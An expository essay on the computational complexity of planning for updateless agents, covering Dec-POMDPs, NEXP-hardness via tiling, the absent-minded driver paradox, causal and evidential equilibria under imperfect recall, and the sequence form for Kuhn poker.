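An updateless agent with many linked histories is like a team whose members cannot talk to each other. Each member sees different things, and its best act depends on what the others would do after observations it knows nothing about. Computer scientists have proved how hard it is to plan for such a team, and the proof needs only small changes to apply to a single agent and a predictor.

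### One agent and two doors

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of one agent acting on incomplete information. The world is always in one of finitely many states, which the agent cannot see directly. At each step the agent acts, the state may change, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The agent's goal is to maximise expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

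In a well-known example, the agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and riches behind the other. It can open a door or listen. Listening slightly reduces its reward, and the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85 percent of the time. If it starts out thinking both sides are equally likely and hears the tiger on the left, its probability for "left" rises to 85 percent. Hearing the tiger on the left again raises it to 97 percent, while hearing it on the right would return it to 50 percent.

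This probability is the agent's belief state. In general, a belief state assigns a probability to each state of the world, given everything the agent has done and observed. The agent needs only its belief state and the number of steps left to choose optimally, so it doesn't have to remember its history. After three sounds, for example, there are eight possible histories but only four belief states, because only the number of sounds from each side matters.

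Compression works less well in other problems, where every history may lead to a different belief state. An agent that updates perfectly still has to work out what it would do after each future observation before it can evaluate its first act. The PSPACE-completeness result in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* applies to this agent, so updating alone does not make planning easy. But it lets the agent work through the tree one branch at a time and reuse the same memory for each, which is why the problem needs only polynomial memory even though it may take exponential time.

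Some POMDPs are much easier than the worst case. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, study problems in which a guess at the state from the latest observation alone has at least a fixed chance of being right, whatever the true state is. Over enough recent steps, at least one guess was almost certainly right. The agent doesn't know which one, but it can summarise its history by what happened recently and a set of probabilities for when its last correct guess occurred. Their algorithm gets within any chosen margin of the best expected reward in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most the problem's size raised to a power that grows only about as fast as the logarithm of that size.

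### Adding a partner

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) puts a second agent in front of the same doors. Each agent hears its own sounds, which may differ from its partner's, and both receive the same reward. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is. If either opens a door, the tiger's position is random again at the next step. The rewards below are for a tiger on the left, and those for a tiger on the right are the mirror image.

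| | Partner listens | Partner opens left | Partner opens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent listens | −2 | −101 | +9 |
| Agent opens left | −101 | −50 | −100 |
| Agent opens right | +9 | −100 | +20 |

This is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. The agents can agree on a joint policy in advance, so each knows what its partner would do after any sequence of sounds. But during play, neither learns which sounds the other has heard.

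An agent's belief about the tiger is no longer enough to choose an act. Suppose the agent has heard one sound from the left and so thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the tiger is behind the left-hand door. If its partner is about to listen, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −7.5 on the current step, and listening is better at −2. If its partner is about to open the right-hand door, opening it too has an expected reward of 9.5 on that step, and listening has −7.5. The agent's best act therefore depends on its partner's act, which depends on what the partner has heard.

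The agent therefore needs joint probabilities for the tiger's position and the sounds its partner has heard. The number of sequences the partner may have heard doubles with each step, so the number of probabilities grows quickly. These probabilities are also defined only once the partner's policy is fixed, but the planner has to choose both policies.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether a team can achieve a given expected reward is NEXP-complete for any fixed team size of two or more, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. The problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP. They add that an exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for a single agent.

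### A policy as a tiling

The proof starts from a puzzle about covering an n-by-n grid with square tiles of several types. The rules restrict which types may go side by side and which may go one above the other, and one particular type must go in the upper left corner. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete when n is written in binary. The number 1,024 has only eleven binary digits, but a grid of that width has 1,048,576 squares. With three types of tile, there are about 10^500,000 ways to cover it.

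Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a problem for two agents:

1. The environment picks two squares at random, flipping a coin for each binary digit of their coordinates. When n is 1,024, this takes 40 flips. Agent 1 sees only the digits of the first square and agent 2 sees only those of the second.
2. Each agent names a type of tile for its square.
3. The environment checks the answers. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match. If the first square is the upper left corner, it must have the required tile. If the first square is immediately to the left of the second, or directly above it, the rules must allow those two tiles in that arrangement.
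4. The team receives 0 if its answers pass every check that applies, and −1 otherwise.

An agent's policy assigns a tile to every square it might see, so the policy is a tiling. If some tiling obeys the rules, both agents can follow it and the team always receives 0. Conversely, a team with an expected reward of 0 must pass the checks for every pair of squares, because any pair could come up. The check for identical squares ensures that both agents use the same tiling, and the other checks ensure that this tiling obeys the rules. A method that tells whether the team can achieve an expected reward of 0 would therefore also solve the puzzle.

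The proof also needs the team's problem to have a short description. Recording both squares in the state would take about 10^12 states when n is 1,024, so the state records only how the squares are related. The environment alternates between the squares as it flips the coins, starting with the least significant digits, so it can compare the coordinates as they arrive. For example, if 5 (101 in binary) is written above 6 (110), the pairs of digits from right to left are 1 above 0, 0 above 1, and 1 above 1. Any number written above its successor has zero or more pairs with 1 above 0, then one pair with 0 above 1, then only matching pairs. A simple device can recognise this pattern without storing the numbers, so the number of states is polynomial in the number of digits of n.

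A single agent who saw both squares would find the task easy, because it could name any two tiles that pass the checks for that pair of squares, even if they conflict with its answers for other pairs. The team's task is hard because each agent must name a tile without knowing which square its partner has seen, so the tile has to fit with all the neighbouring tiles.

### One agent and a predictor

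Bernstein and colleagues do not discuss predictors, and the following extension of their proof is not from the literature. It replaces the team with one updateless agent. The environment picks two squares as before and shows the agent the first. The agent names a tile, and a reliable predictor works out which tile the agent would have named if it had seen the second square instead. The environment then applies the same checks and gives the same rewards.

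The check for identical squares is no longer needed, because one policy gives only one answer for each square. The agent's policy is again a tiling, and its expected reward is 0 exactly when the tiling obeys the rules. Finding the best policy is therefore NEXP-hard when the environment is given by a short description, such as a program that flips the coins, passes the second square to the predictor and applies the checks.

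The tiling environment is provably intractable, whereas the environment that rewards satisfying a formula is intractable only if P and NP differ. Each check in the tiling environment involves at most two histories, but the number of linked histories is n², which is exponential in the length of the description.

An agent that updates on its square and treats its answers elsewhere as given has a much easier choice. It only needs a tile that fits the ones it would name for the squares to the right and below. But this doesn't determine what those other answers should be, and answers chosen one at a time may not form a tiling that obeys the rules.

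In this environment only the exact optimum is hard to find. When n is 1,024, the chance that the first square is directly left of or directly above the second is about two in a million. An agent that puts the right tile in the corner and ignores every other rule therefore loses almost nothing.

Other environments do not allow such an easy approximation. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, report a result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best joint policy is NEXP-hard. The result also applies to a single agent choosing a whole policy, because a predictor can turn any two-agent problem into a one-agent problem. The environment tells the agent that it is member 1 of a team, and at each step the predictor supplies the action the agent would take if it were member 2 and had made member 2's observations. The agent's policy then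 covers both roles and earns the same expected reward as the corresponding joint policy.

### Team members and counterfactual selves

The comparison works because both kinds of planner choose a complete set of instructions in advance for agents that share a goal but cannot exchange information. In both cases, some equilibria may also be worse than the best policy.

One difference is that all the members of a team exist. After updating on what it has seen, a team member still wants its act to fit with its partner's, because the partner's act affects the reward both will receive. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has updated on tails has no such reason to care about the heads branch. Someone who rejects updatelessness can therefore accept everything Bernstein and colleagues proved about teams and still refuse to pay Omega.

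Teams may also be able to communicate. If the members could share all their observations instantly and at no cost, they could act as a single agent in an ordinary POMDP. Counterfactual selves have no such option. (Goldman and Zilberstein found that allowing messages, which may have a cost, does not change the worst-case complexity of any of the classes of team problem they studied.)

Two robots pushing a box are linked by ordinary physical causes, whereas one agent's answers in different branches are linked only if there is a predictor or something similar. An ordinary POMDP has no such links, so the NEXP-hardness result matters only to an agent whose prior includes environments with a great many of them.

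### Improving one policy at a time

With a horizon of 4, each agent in the two-agent tiger problem acts after hearing zero, one, two or three sounds. That gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 histories with three possible acts at each, so each agent has 3^15 policies, or 14,348,907. There are about 2 × 10^14 joint policies. An agent facing the doors alone would need to compare acts at no more than 259 histories, even if it recorded its own acts as well as the sounds.

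Nair and colleagues offer a method called joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP), which needs less computation but seeks only a local optimum. It starts with an arbitrary joint policy, holds one agent's policy fixed, and finds the other agent's best response. It then swaps the roles and repeats until neither agent can improve. The expected reward never falls during the search, which ends at an equilibrium.

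When one agent's policy is fixed, its partner faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes the first agent's observations. JESP can therefore use dynamic programming to find the best response instead of testing every policy. Nair and colleagues timed this version on a 2 GHz Pentium 4.

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies | JESP run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
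| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 × 10^6 | under 0.01 s |
| 4 | 15 | 1.4 × 10^7 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 0.02 s |
| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10^14 | 3.8 × 10^29 | 0.11 s |
| 6 | 63 | 1.1 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^60 | 1.4 s |
| 7 | 127 | 3.9 × 10^60 | 1.5 × 10^121 | 30 s |

A version of JESP that found each best response by testing every policy took more than five minutes at horizon 3, and Nair and colleagues could not run it at horizon 4. A faster version's run time still grew by a factor of more than 20 from horizon 6 to horizon 7.

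JESP may find a poor equilibrium. Nair and colleagues also tried a variant in which the agents lose nothing if they open the right-hand door together and find the tiger. Over two steps, opening that door together both times is worth 20, while always listening is worth −4. Always listening is also an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner only listens does worse by opening a door alone. JESP sometimes stopped at an inferior policy, but restarting it from other random policies led to the best one.

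Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, note that improving one agent's policy at a time has guarantees in two-player zero-sum games, but often ends in a suboptimal equilibrium when agents cooperate. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate this with a game in which two players receive 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if their choices differ. If each player initially chooses A with probability 0.9, A is the best response for both, and the search stops at a payoff of 2.

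An updateless agent could use the same method on its own policy, revising its acts at some histories while holding the rest fixed. It would run the same risk of stopping too early.

### Problems with special structure

Some team problems are easier than the worst case. In the easiest case Goldman and Zilberstein describe, each agent has its own part of the state, neither agent's acts or observations affect the other's part, and the reward is a sum of separate rewards. If the agents' observations together also determine the full state, the problem splits into independent Markov decision processes. Relaxing these conditions in different ways produces classes of problems whose complexity ranges from P to NEXP.

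*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) considers problems in which the only uncertainty is about the starting state. Given that state, the agents' acts determine everything that happens, including what each agent observes. If all but one of the agents have fixed policies, the remaining agent faces a deterministic POMDP, for which fast algorithms exist. The paper's method, IDPP, is a version of JESP that uses one of these algorithms to find each best response.

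IDPP was tested on a problem in which two agents travel to their goals through a network where some roads may be blocked. The largest instance had 14 uncertain roads and more than 10 million states. IDPP took about 28 minutes and achieved an average return of 873, compared with 69 minutes and 531 for an earlier JESP method. An algorithm designed to find the optimum ran out of memory on an instance with only about 2,600 states, even with the horizon cut to 10. IDPP's policies are equilibria, but nobody knows how far they are from the best joint policy on the large instances.

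A planner can also save computation when agents are interchangeable, because it needs to track only how many agents follow each policy. In the tiger problem with a horizon of 2, each agent has 27 policies. Twelve interchangeable agents would have 1.5 × 10^17 joint policies, but only about 2.7 billion ways to be distributed among the policies. Karabulut and Braun (2026) prove in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* that if the horizon and the number of groups of interchangeable agents are fixed, both the number of distributions and the running time of their algorithm are polynomial in the number of agents.

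The degree of that polynomial depends on the number of policies available to one agent. At horizon 4 in the tiger problem, the number of distributions is a polynomial of degree 14,348,906. Karabulut and Braun conclude that counting helps only when there are many agents. With two agents at horizon 2, it reduces 729 joint policies only to 378.

Sinha and colleagues limit what the agents can remember. In their main experiments, each agent chooses its act based on its latest observation and one of two memory states, and also chooses its memory state for the next step. The agents take turns improving their policies, as in JESP, but each moves only part of the way towards its best response. The search also gives extra weight to high rewards at first and gradually removes that weight. The search's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, including the number of memory states.

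On the tiger problem with a horizon of 6, this method achieved an expected reward of 10.38, matching the best results from methods that use longer histories. Without the extra weight and the partial steps, the search stopped at −12, which is the reward for listening at every step. At horizon 100, the method achieved 120.3 with two memory states and 152.0 with four, while the best method that uses longer histories reached 170.9.

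Limiting memory does not make every problem easy, even with one agent. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000), finding the best policy with a short description in a POMDP is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP.

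## The absent-minded driver: global optima and local equilibria

An agent that keeps only a short summary of its past may reach two decision points in a row and be unable to tell them apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call this absent-mindedness. In their example, a man in a bar plans his drive home. The first exit on the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at the second he will not remember passing the first.

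Both exits belong to one information set, so the driver's policy has to treat them the same way. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. He can do better by randomising at each exit. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3, so continuing with probability 2/3 is ex ante optimal. The driver has to make a separate random draw at each exit. If he made a single draw in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", his expected payoff would be at most 1.

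### Second thoughts at an exit

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise and has decided always to continue. When he reaches an exit, he notes that this plan takes him past both exits, so he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each. Exiting now would yield 0 or 4, an average of 2, while continuing yields 1. His plan now looks like a mistake, even though he knew he would reach an exit and his preferences have not changed.

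Randomising does not remove the conflict. With p = 2/3, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three. A natural probability for being at the first exit is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. Call this probability α. If he switches to continuing with probability q, both here and at any later exit, he expects

α(4q − 3q²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3q)

With α = 0.6, keeping q = 2/3 is worth 1.6 and switching to q = 1/3 is worth 1.8. But a driver who reasons this way will also switch at the first exit, and continuing with probability 1/3 at both exits has an ex ante value of only 1. The only policy he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an ex ante value of about 1.19.

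An updateless driver avoids the problem by continuing with probability 2/3 at every intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to this policy is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", although they say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

### What the driver controls

The calculation above assumes that if the driver changes his mind at one exit, the change also applies at any later exit. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver can choose his act only at the exit where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given.

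Suppose the driver thinks there is a 0.6 chance that he is at the first exit, and takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein examine this approach too, and prove that the ex ante optimal policy is consistent with it in every decision problem.

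Gilboa reaches the same policy in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* by replacing the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein object that this is a different problem. The two agents also have an equilibrium, worth 2, in which one always exits and the other always continues. No policy of the driver's can achieve that value.

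They also question Aumann and colleagues' assumption, asking why a driver who changes his mind now should not treat this as evidence of what he would do later in identical circumstances. In their view, the standard description of a decision problem does not settle what the driver controls.

Another dispute concerns the driver's beliefs. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox depends on a particular answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. "Thirders" say that when she wakes, her probability for heads should be 1/3, because one in three wakings follows heads. "Halvers" say it should still be 1/2.

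For the driver with p = 2/3, a thirder counts visits and assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first exit. A halver starts from the probabilities of whole trips. One trip in three ends at the first exit, and the other two reach both exits, so he divides their probability equally between the exits. He therefore assigns probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 to being at the first exit.

The table combines these two kinds of belief with three views of what the driver's choice determines. Each entry gives the probability of continuing that he would not want to revise, followed by its ex ante value.

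| What his choice determines | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current act | 0.667 (value 1.333) | 0.743 (value 1.316) |
| The current act and any later one | 0.444 (value 1.185) | 0.500 (value 1.250) |
| His acts at both exits, even one already passed | 0.528 (value 1.275) | 0.667 (value 1.333) |

Two combinations recover the ex ante optimum. Halving removes the paradox, but only if the driver also treats his present choice as determining what he did at an exit he may already have passed.

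A bet shows why the combination matters. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can accept a bet that pays her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. A halver who considers only the current bet expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so on average she loses 45 cents per experiment. Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet like this to criticise halving. The criticism fails if the halver assumes she will make the same choice at every waking, because she then foresees the average loss and declines.

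Thirding also has an odd consequence. The driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 once he reaches an exit. Grove and Halpern point out in the same debate that he would then refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop, although he would have thought it fair before setting out. His valuation rises because thirding gives extra weight to trips that reach both exits, and only those trips have a nonzero payoff. The higher valuation gives him no reason to change his policy if he controls only the current act.

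### Utility as a polynomial

The formula 4p − 3p² is an instance of a general rule. Under any policy, expected utility is a sum over the possible endings z, where u(z) is the utility of an ending:

U(policy) = Σ_z u(z) × (product of the probabilities along the path to z)

Chance probabilities are fixed numbers, so U is a polynomial in the probabilities that the policy assigns to acts. Its degree is at most the largest number of decisions on any path.

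The driver's polynomial contains p² because his information set occurs twice on the way to the motel. Without absent-mindedness, no information set occurs twice on a path, so U is linear in the probabilities at each information set when the rest of the policy is fixed. The agent can therefore move all the probability at an information set to the best act without lowering U. Doing this at each information set in turn produces a policy that never randomises and is at least as good as the original. Only an absent-minded agent can do strictly better by randomising, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to Isbell.

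The translation also works in reverse. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial in such probabilities into a decision problem. Take U = 5abx + b(1 − x), where a and b are the probabilities of acts L and R at one information set, and x is the probability of act X at another. The construction has three steps:

1. Chance picks one of the two terms, each with probability 1/2.
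2. The agent makes one decision for each factor in the term, without knowing which term chance picked or how many decisions it has made. For the first term it must choose L, then R, then X. For the second it must choose R and then Y, the alternative to X.
3. If every choice is right, the agent receives the term's coefficient multiplied by the number of terms, which is 10 for the first term and 2 for the second. Otherwise it receives nothing.

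Its expected utility is ½ × 10abx + ½ × 2b(1 − x), which equals U. Choosing a policy under imperfect recall is therefore as hard as maximising a polynomial over probabilities, and such a polynomial can have many separate local maxima.

### Two kinds of local equilibrium

Tewolde and colleagues study both combinations that recover the driver's optimum. One uses causal decision theory, in which the agent considers only what its present act causes and so holds its behaviour at all other decision points fixed. The other uses evidential decision theory, in which the agent treats its present choice as evidence of what it does whenever it is in the same information set.

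For causal reasoning, the agent forms beliefs by generalised thirding. If h is a decision point in information set I, then

P(at h) = P(reaching h) / (expected number of visits to I)

The agent values an act by averaging over the points in I, assuming it takes the act once and otherwise follows its policy. A policy is a causal equilibrium if, at every information set the agent can reach under it, each act the agent might take has the highest value by this measure.

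For evidential reasoning, the agent uses generalised double halving. It assigns probabilities to whole paths that pass through I:

P(path to ending z) = P(reaching z) / P(reaching I at least once)

It then compares all possible distributions over acts, assuming that it would use the new distribution on every visit to I. Because this choice does not affect the probability of reaching I at least once, the comparison ranks distributions by ex ante utility, with the policy at other information sets held fixed. An evidential equilibrium is therefore a local equilibrium in the same sense as in the numbered copies and the coin problem, whereas a causal equilibrium has to pass a weaker test.

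The weaker test has a simple meaning in terms of the polynomial. The slope of U in the direction of an act equals the act's causal value multiplied by the expected number of visits. For the driver, let c and e be the probabilities of continuing and exiting, so that U = 4ce + c². When c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, the slopes are 4e + 2c and 4c, which both equal 8/3. Dividing by the expected number of visits, 5/3, gives 1.6, the value found earlier for both acts. In general, a policy is a causal equilibrium exactly when no small shift of probability between acts raises U to first order. (Mathematicians call such points Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points.)

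Every ex ante optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Neither converse holds, as a game with no chance moves from Tewolde and colleagues shows. At the first information set, the agent chooses L, C or R. Choosing L returns it to the same information set, and it does not remember having been there. At the second information set, it chooses X or Y. It receives 5 for the sequence L, R, X, 1 for the sequence R, Y, and 0 for every other sequence. Its expected payoff is therefore 5abx + b(1 − x), where a, b and x are the probabilities of choosing L, R and X.

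If x = 1, utility is 5ab, which is greatest when a and b are both 1/2. If x = 0, utility is b, which is at most 1. Utility is linear in x, so no intermediate value does better than the better of the two extremes. The global optimum is therefore to choose L or R with equal probability and then X, for a utility of 1.25.

Suppose the agent's policy is to choose R and then Y, so that b = 1 and x = 0. At the first information set, choosing anything but R lowers its utility as long as it will choose Y. At the second, choosing X would earn nothing, because the agent never chooses L. This policy is an evidential equilibrium with utility 1. To reach the optimum, the agent would have to change its behaviour at both information sets at the same time.

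Causal reasoning can get stuck at a still worse policy, choosing C and then X, which earns nothing. Switching once to L or R also earns nothing, because the agent needs one of each to receive 5. An evidential reasoner would notice that mixing L and R on every visit is worth 1.25.

| Policy | Ex ante utility | Causal equilibrium | Evidential equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | yes | no |
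| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes |

As in the coin problem, local reasoning can confirm the best policy but can also lead to a worse one. The difference in value between them has no upper limit. If the payoff of 5 were raised to 4,000, the optimum would be worth 1,000, and the policy of choosing R and then Y would still be an equilibrium worth 1.

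This difficulty doesn't show up in the driver's problem because that problem has only one causal equilibrium. When there are several, an agent that takes its other behaviour as given needs a way to choose the best one. Aumann and colleagues, as quoted by Piccione and Rubinstein, acknowledge this and hold that because the driver is absent-minded, coordination "can take place only before he starts out".

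With perfect recall, local checks are enough to find the best policy, as long as the agent also checks its acts at points it does not expect to reach. Otherwise it might avoid a good branch because it plans to act badly there, and never correct the plan because it never enters the branch. Backward induction covers these points automatically. (Some problems with imperfect recall can also be rewritten as larger ones with perfect recall.)

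### The cost of finding each kind of policy

Finding the global optimum is the hardest of these tasks. Deciding whether some policy has an ex ante utility of at least a target t is NP-hard, even when the agent has a single information set.

Finding the best policy can be NP-hard even when the agent has only one information set. Suppose the agent names one of n people, forgets having done so, and names one again. It receives 1 if it has named two different people who know each other, and 0 otherwise. If k people all know one another, naming each of them with probability 1/k gives an expected payoff of 1 − 1/k. By a classical theorem of graph theory, this is the best possible payoff when k is the size of the largest such group. The size of that group can therefore be calculated from the best policy's expected payoff, and computing this size is NP-hard.

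The hardness does not depend on absent-mindedness. Tewolde and colleagues also prove hardness using a version of the random-clause problem described earlier, in which the agent forgets the values it has already assigned.

The exact problem is complete for a class called the existential theory of the reals, a result that *Imperfect-Recall Games* credits to Gimbert and colleagues. This class contains the problems that can be restated as asking whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. For the driver, the question is whether there is a p between 0 and 1 for which 4p − 3p² is at least t. The class contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Nobody has shown that the exact problem is in NP, partly because an optimal policy may need irrational probabilities, which the agent cannot write out in full as a certificate.

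If a small error is acceptable, the decision problem becomes NP-complete. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it remains NP-hard even when the allowed error is a larger fixed ε, provided ε is below 1/8. The task is then to distinguish problems in which some policy reaches t from those in which every policy falls short of t by at least ε.

Causal equilibria are easier to find. An agent can look for one by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises U fastest. Finding one to high precision is complete for CLS, short for "continuous local search", a class of problems that ask for a point where small steps bring no further improvement. Computer scientists do not expect a polynomial-time method for all of CLS, but its problems cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals its mirror-image class, co-NP, which most of them also doubt. (The 2023 proof covered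 only problems with a known lower bound on how often the agent visits any information set it can reach. *Imperfect-Recall Games* removes this restriction by measuring gains from the ex ante point of view.)

Finding an evidential equilibrium is NP-hard in general. When the agent has only one information set, as in the game of naming people, an evidential equilibrium is the global optimum. The difficulty comes from the many acts the agent can mix at the same information set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that if the number of acts at each information set has a fixed limit, the problem is complete for PLS. PLS covers searches that improve a solution step by step until no allowed step helps, and it contains CLS.

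The table gives results for a single agent. "High precision" means the permitted error can be exponentially small relative to the problem's size, and "moderate precision" means it shrinks only polynomially.

| Task | High precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a policy can reach a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an evidential equilibrium, any number of acts | NP-hard | no polynomial-time method unless NP = ZPP |
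| Find an evidential equilibrium, limited number of acts | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| Find a causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

(ZPP contains the problems that a randomised program can solve without error in polynomial time on average. Few computer scientists expect it to equal NP.)

With several players, an equilibrium may not exist. In one example from the 2024 paper, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before kicking. She can score only if the two choices match. If she picks at random, her choices often differ, but if she favours one side, the goalkeeper can exploit it. No pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. Deciding whether a game of this kind has even an approximate Nash or evidential equilibrium is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP.

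Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that causal equilibria always exist in games with any number of players. Finding one is complete for the complexity class PPAD, as is finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

In both papers, Tewolde and colleagues ask whether these results favour causal reasoning for agents with limited computing power. The results show that such an agent can more easily find a policy that it has no local reason to abandon. But the policy may be as poor as choosing C and then X. Gradient ascent can escape that policy if a small random change gives both L and R some probability, because each then makes the other worth choosing. The same change does not help an agent that chooses R and then Y, since X becomes the better act only when the probability of L exceeds 1/5. Restarting the search from other random policies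 may help, as it did for JESP, but the agent has to compare whole policies by their ex ante utility to decide which result to keep.

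## Kuhn poker: optimising a whole tree with perfect recall

An agent with perfect recall avoids the driver's difficulties. It can find its best policy efficiently even against an opponent who hides information and tries to exploit it. The standard small example is the three-card game in Kuhn's 1950 paper, *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. The game is small enough to compute every optimal policy, but it still allows bluffing.

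Each player puts one unit into the pot and draws a card from a three-card deck of Jack, Queen and King. The first player either checks (passes) or bets one more unit. If she bets, her opponent folds or calls. If she checks, he can check too, which ends the hand, or he can bet, in which case she folds or calls. A player who folds loses the unit already in the pot. Otherwise the player with the higher card wins one unit if nobody bet, and two if one player bet and the other called. There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so the game has 30 endings.

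Each player has six information sets (Farina 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*). The first player has one for each card at the start and one for each card after she checks and the opponent bets. The opponent has one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet.

### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

Game theorists distinguish three ways of specifying what a player will do:

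- A pure strategy fixes one act at each information set. The first player has 2^6 = 64 of them. (Kuhn counts 27, because he merges those that differ only in what she would do after a check she never makes.)
- A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy. The player draws one before the game and follows it throughout.
- A behavioural strategy assigns probabilities to the acts at each information set, and the player makes a fresh draw each time she acts. In Kuhn poker this takes only six numbers.

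Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by using only behavioural strategies. For every mixed strategy there is a behavioural one that gives each ending the same probability, whatever the other players do.

The table shows two of Kuhn's optimal mixed strategies for the first player. She always checks with a Queen. If she checks and the second player bets, she folds a Jack and calls with a King.

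| With a Jack | With a Queen, facing a bet | With a King | Probability in one mixture | Probability in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Fold | Check | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Check | Call | Bet | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Bet | Fold | Check | 1/6 | 0 |
| Bet | Call | Bet | 0 | 1/6 |

In both mixtures she bets with a Jack 1/6 of the time, calls with a Queen half the time and bets with a King half the time. The mixtures differ in whether the plans that include bluffing with a Jack also include betting with a King. This makes no difference to her opponent, because she holds only one card per hand. A predictor that read her whole plan could tell the mixtures apart.

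Converting a mixed strategy means dividing the probability that the player's plan includes a given act and all her earlier acts on the path by the probability that it includes the earlier acts. *Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) gives the short proof that this works. When we multiply these fractions along a path, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the probability that the mixed strategy gives to all her acts on that path. The calculation needs perfect recall because the earlier acts must be the same at every point in an information set.

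Strass also gives an example in which forgetting breaks the equivalence. A player chooses L or R, an opponent moves unseen, and the player then chooses A or B without remembering her first choice. Suppose her mixed strategy plays L then B with probability 2/5 and R then A with probability 3/5. If she instead draws each choice separately with the same frequencies, she plays L then A or R then B 48 percent of the time. With Strass's payoffs, the mixed strategy is part of an equilibrium that gives her 3, while separate draws against the same opponent would give her 2.64.

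For the absent-minded driver, the advantage is reversed, since separate draws at the exits serve him better than a single draw in the bar.

### Building the sequence form

Behavioural strategies are compact, but they make the expected payoff nonlinear. The probability that the first player checks with a Queen and then calls, for example, is a product of two of her probabilities. The sequence form, which von Stengel (2002) sets out in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, replaces each such product with a single variable. For the first player in Kuhn poker it works as follows:

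1. List her sequences. A sequence consists of all the acts she takes on the way to some point in the tree. For each card she has four: "bet", "check", "check, fold" and "check, call". With the empty sequence, in which she has not yet acted, that makes 13.
2. Give each sequence σ a realisation weight x(σ), the probability that she takes all its acts if the cards and the opponent give her the chance. The empty sequence has weight 1.
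3. Add flow constraints, which make the weights leaving each information set sum to the weight entering it. No weight may be negative. For the Queen the constraints are

   x(check) + x(bet) = 1

   x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check)

4. Record the payoffs. Each ending corresponds to one pair of sequences, one for each player. Its entry in the payoff table is the first player's payoff multiplied by 1/6, the probability of the deal. Only 30 of the 13 × 13 = 169 entries are nonzero, whereas a table of pure strategies would have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries.
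5. Add the opponent's best reply. For each of his information sets, introduce a variable that is at most the first player's payoff from each act he could take there. Then choose her weights and these six variables together to maximise the sum of the six.

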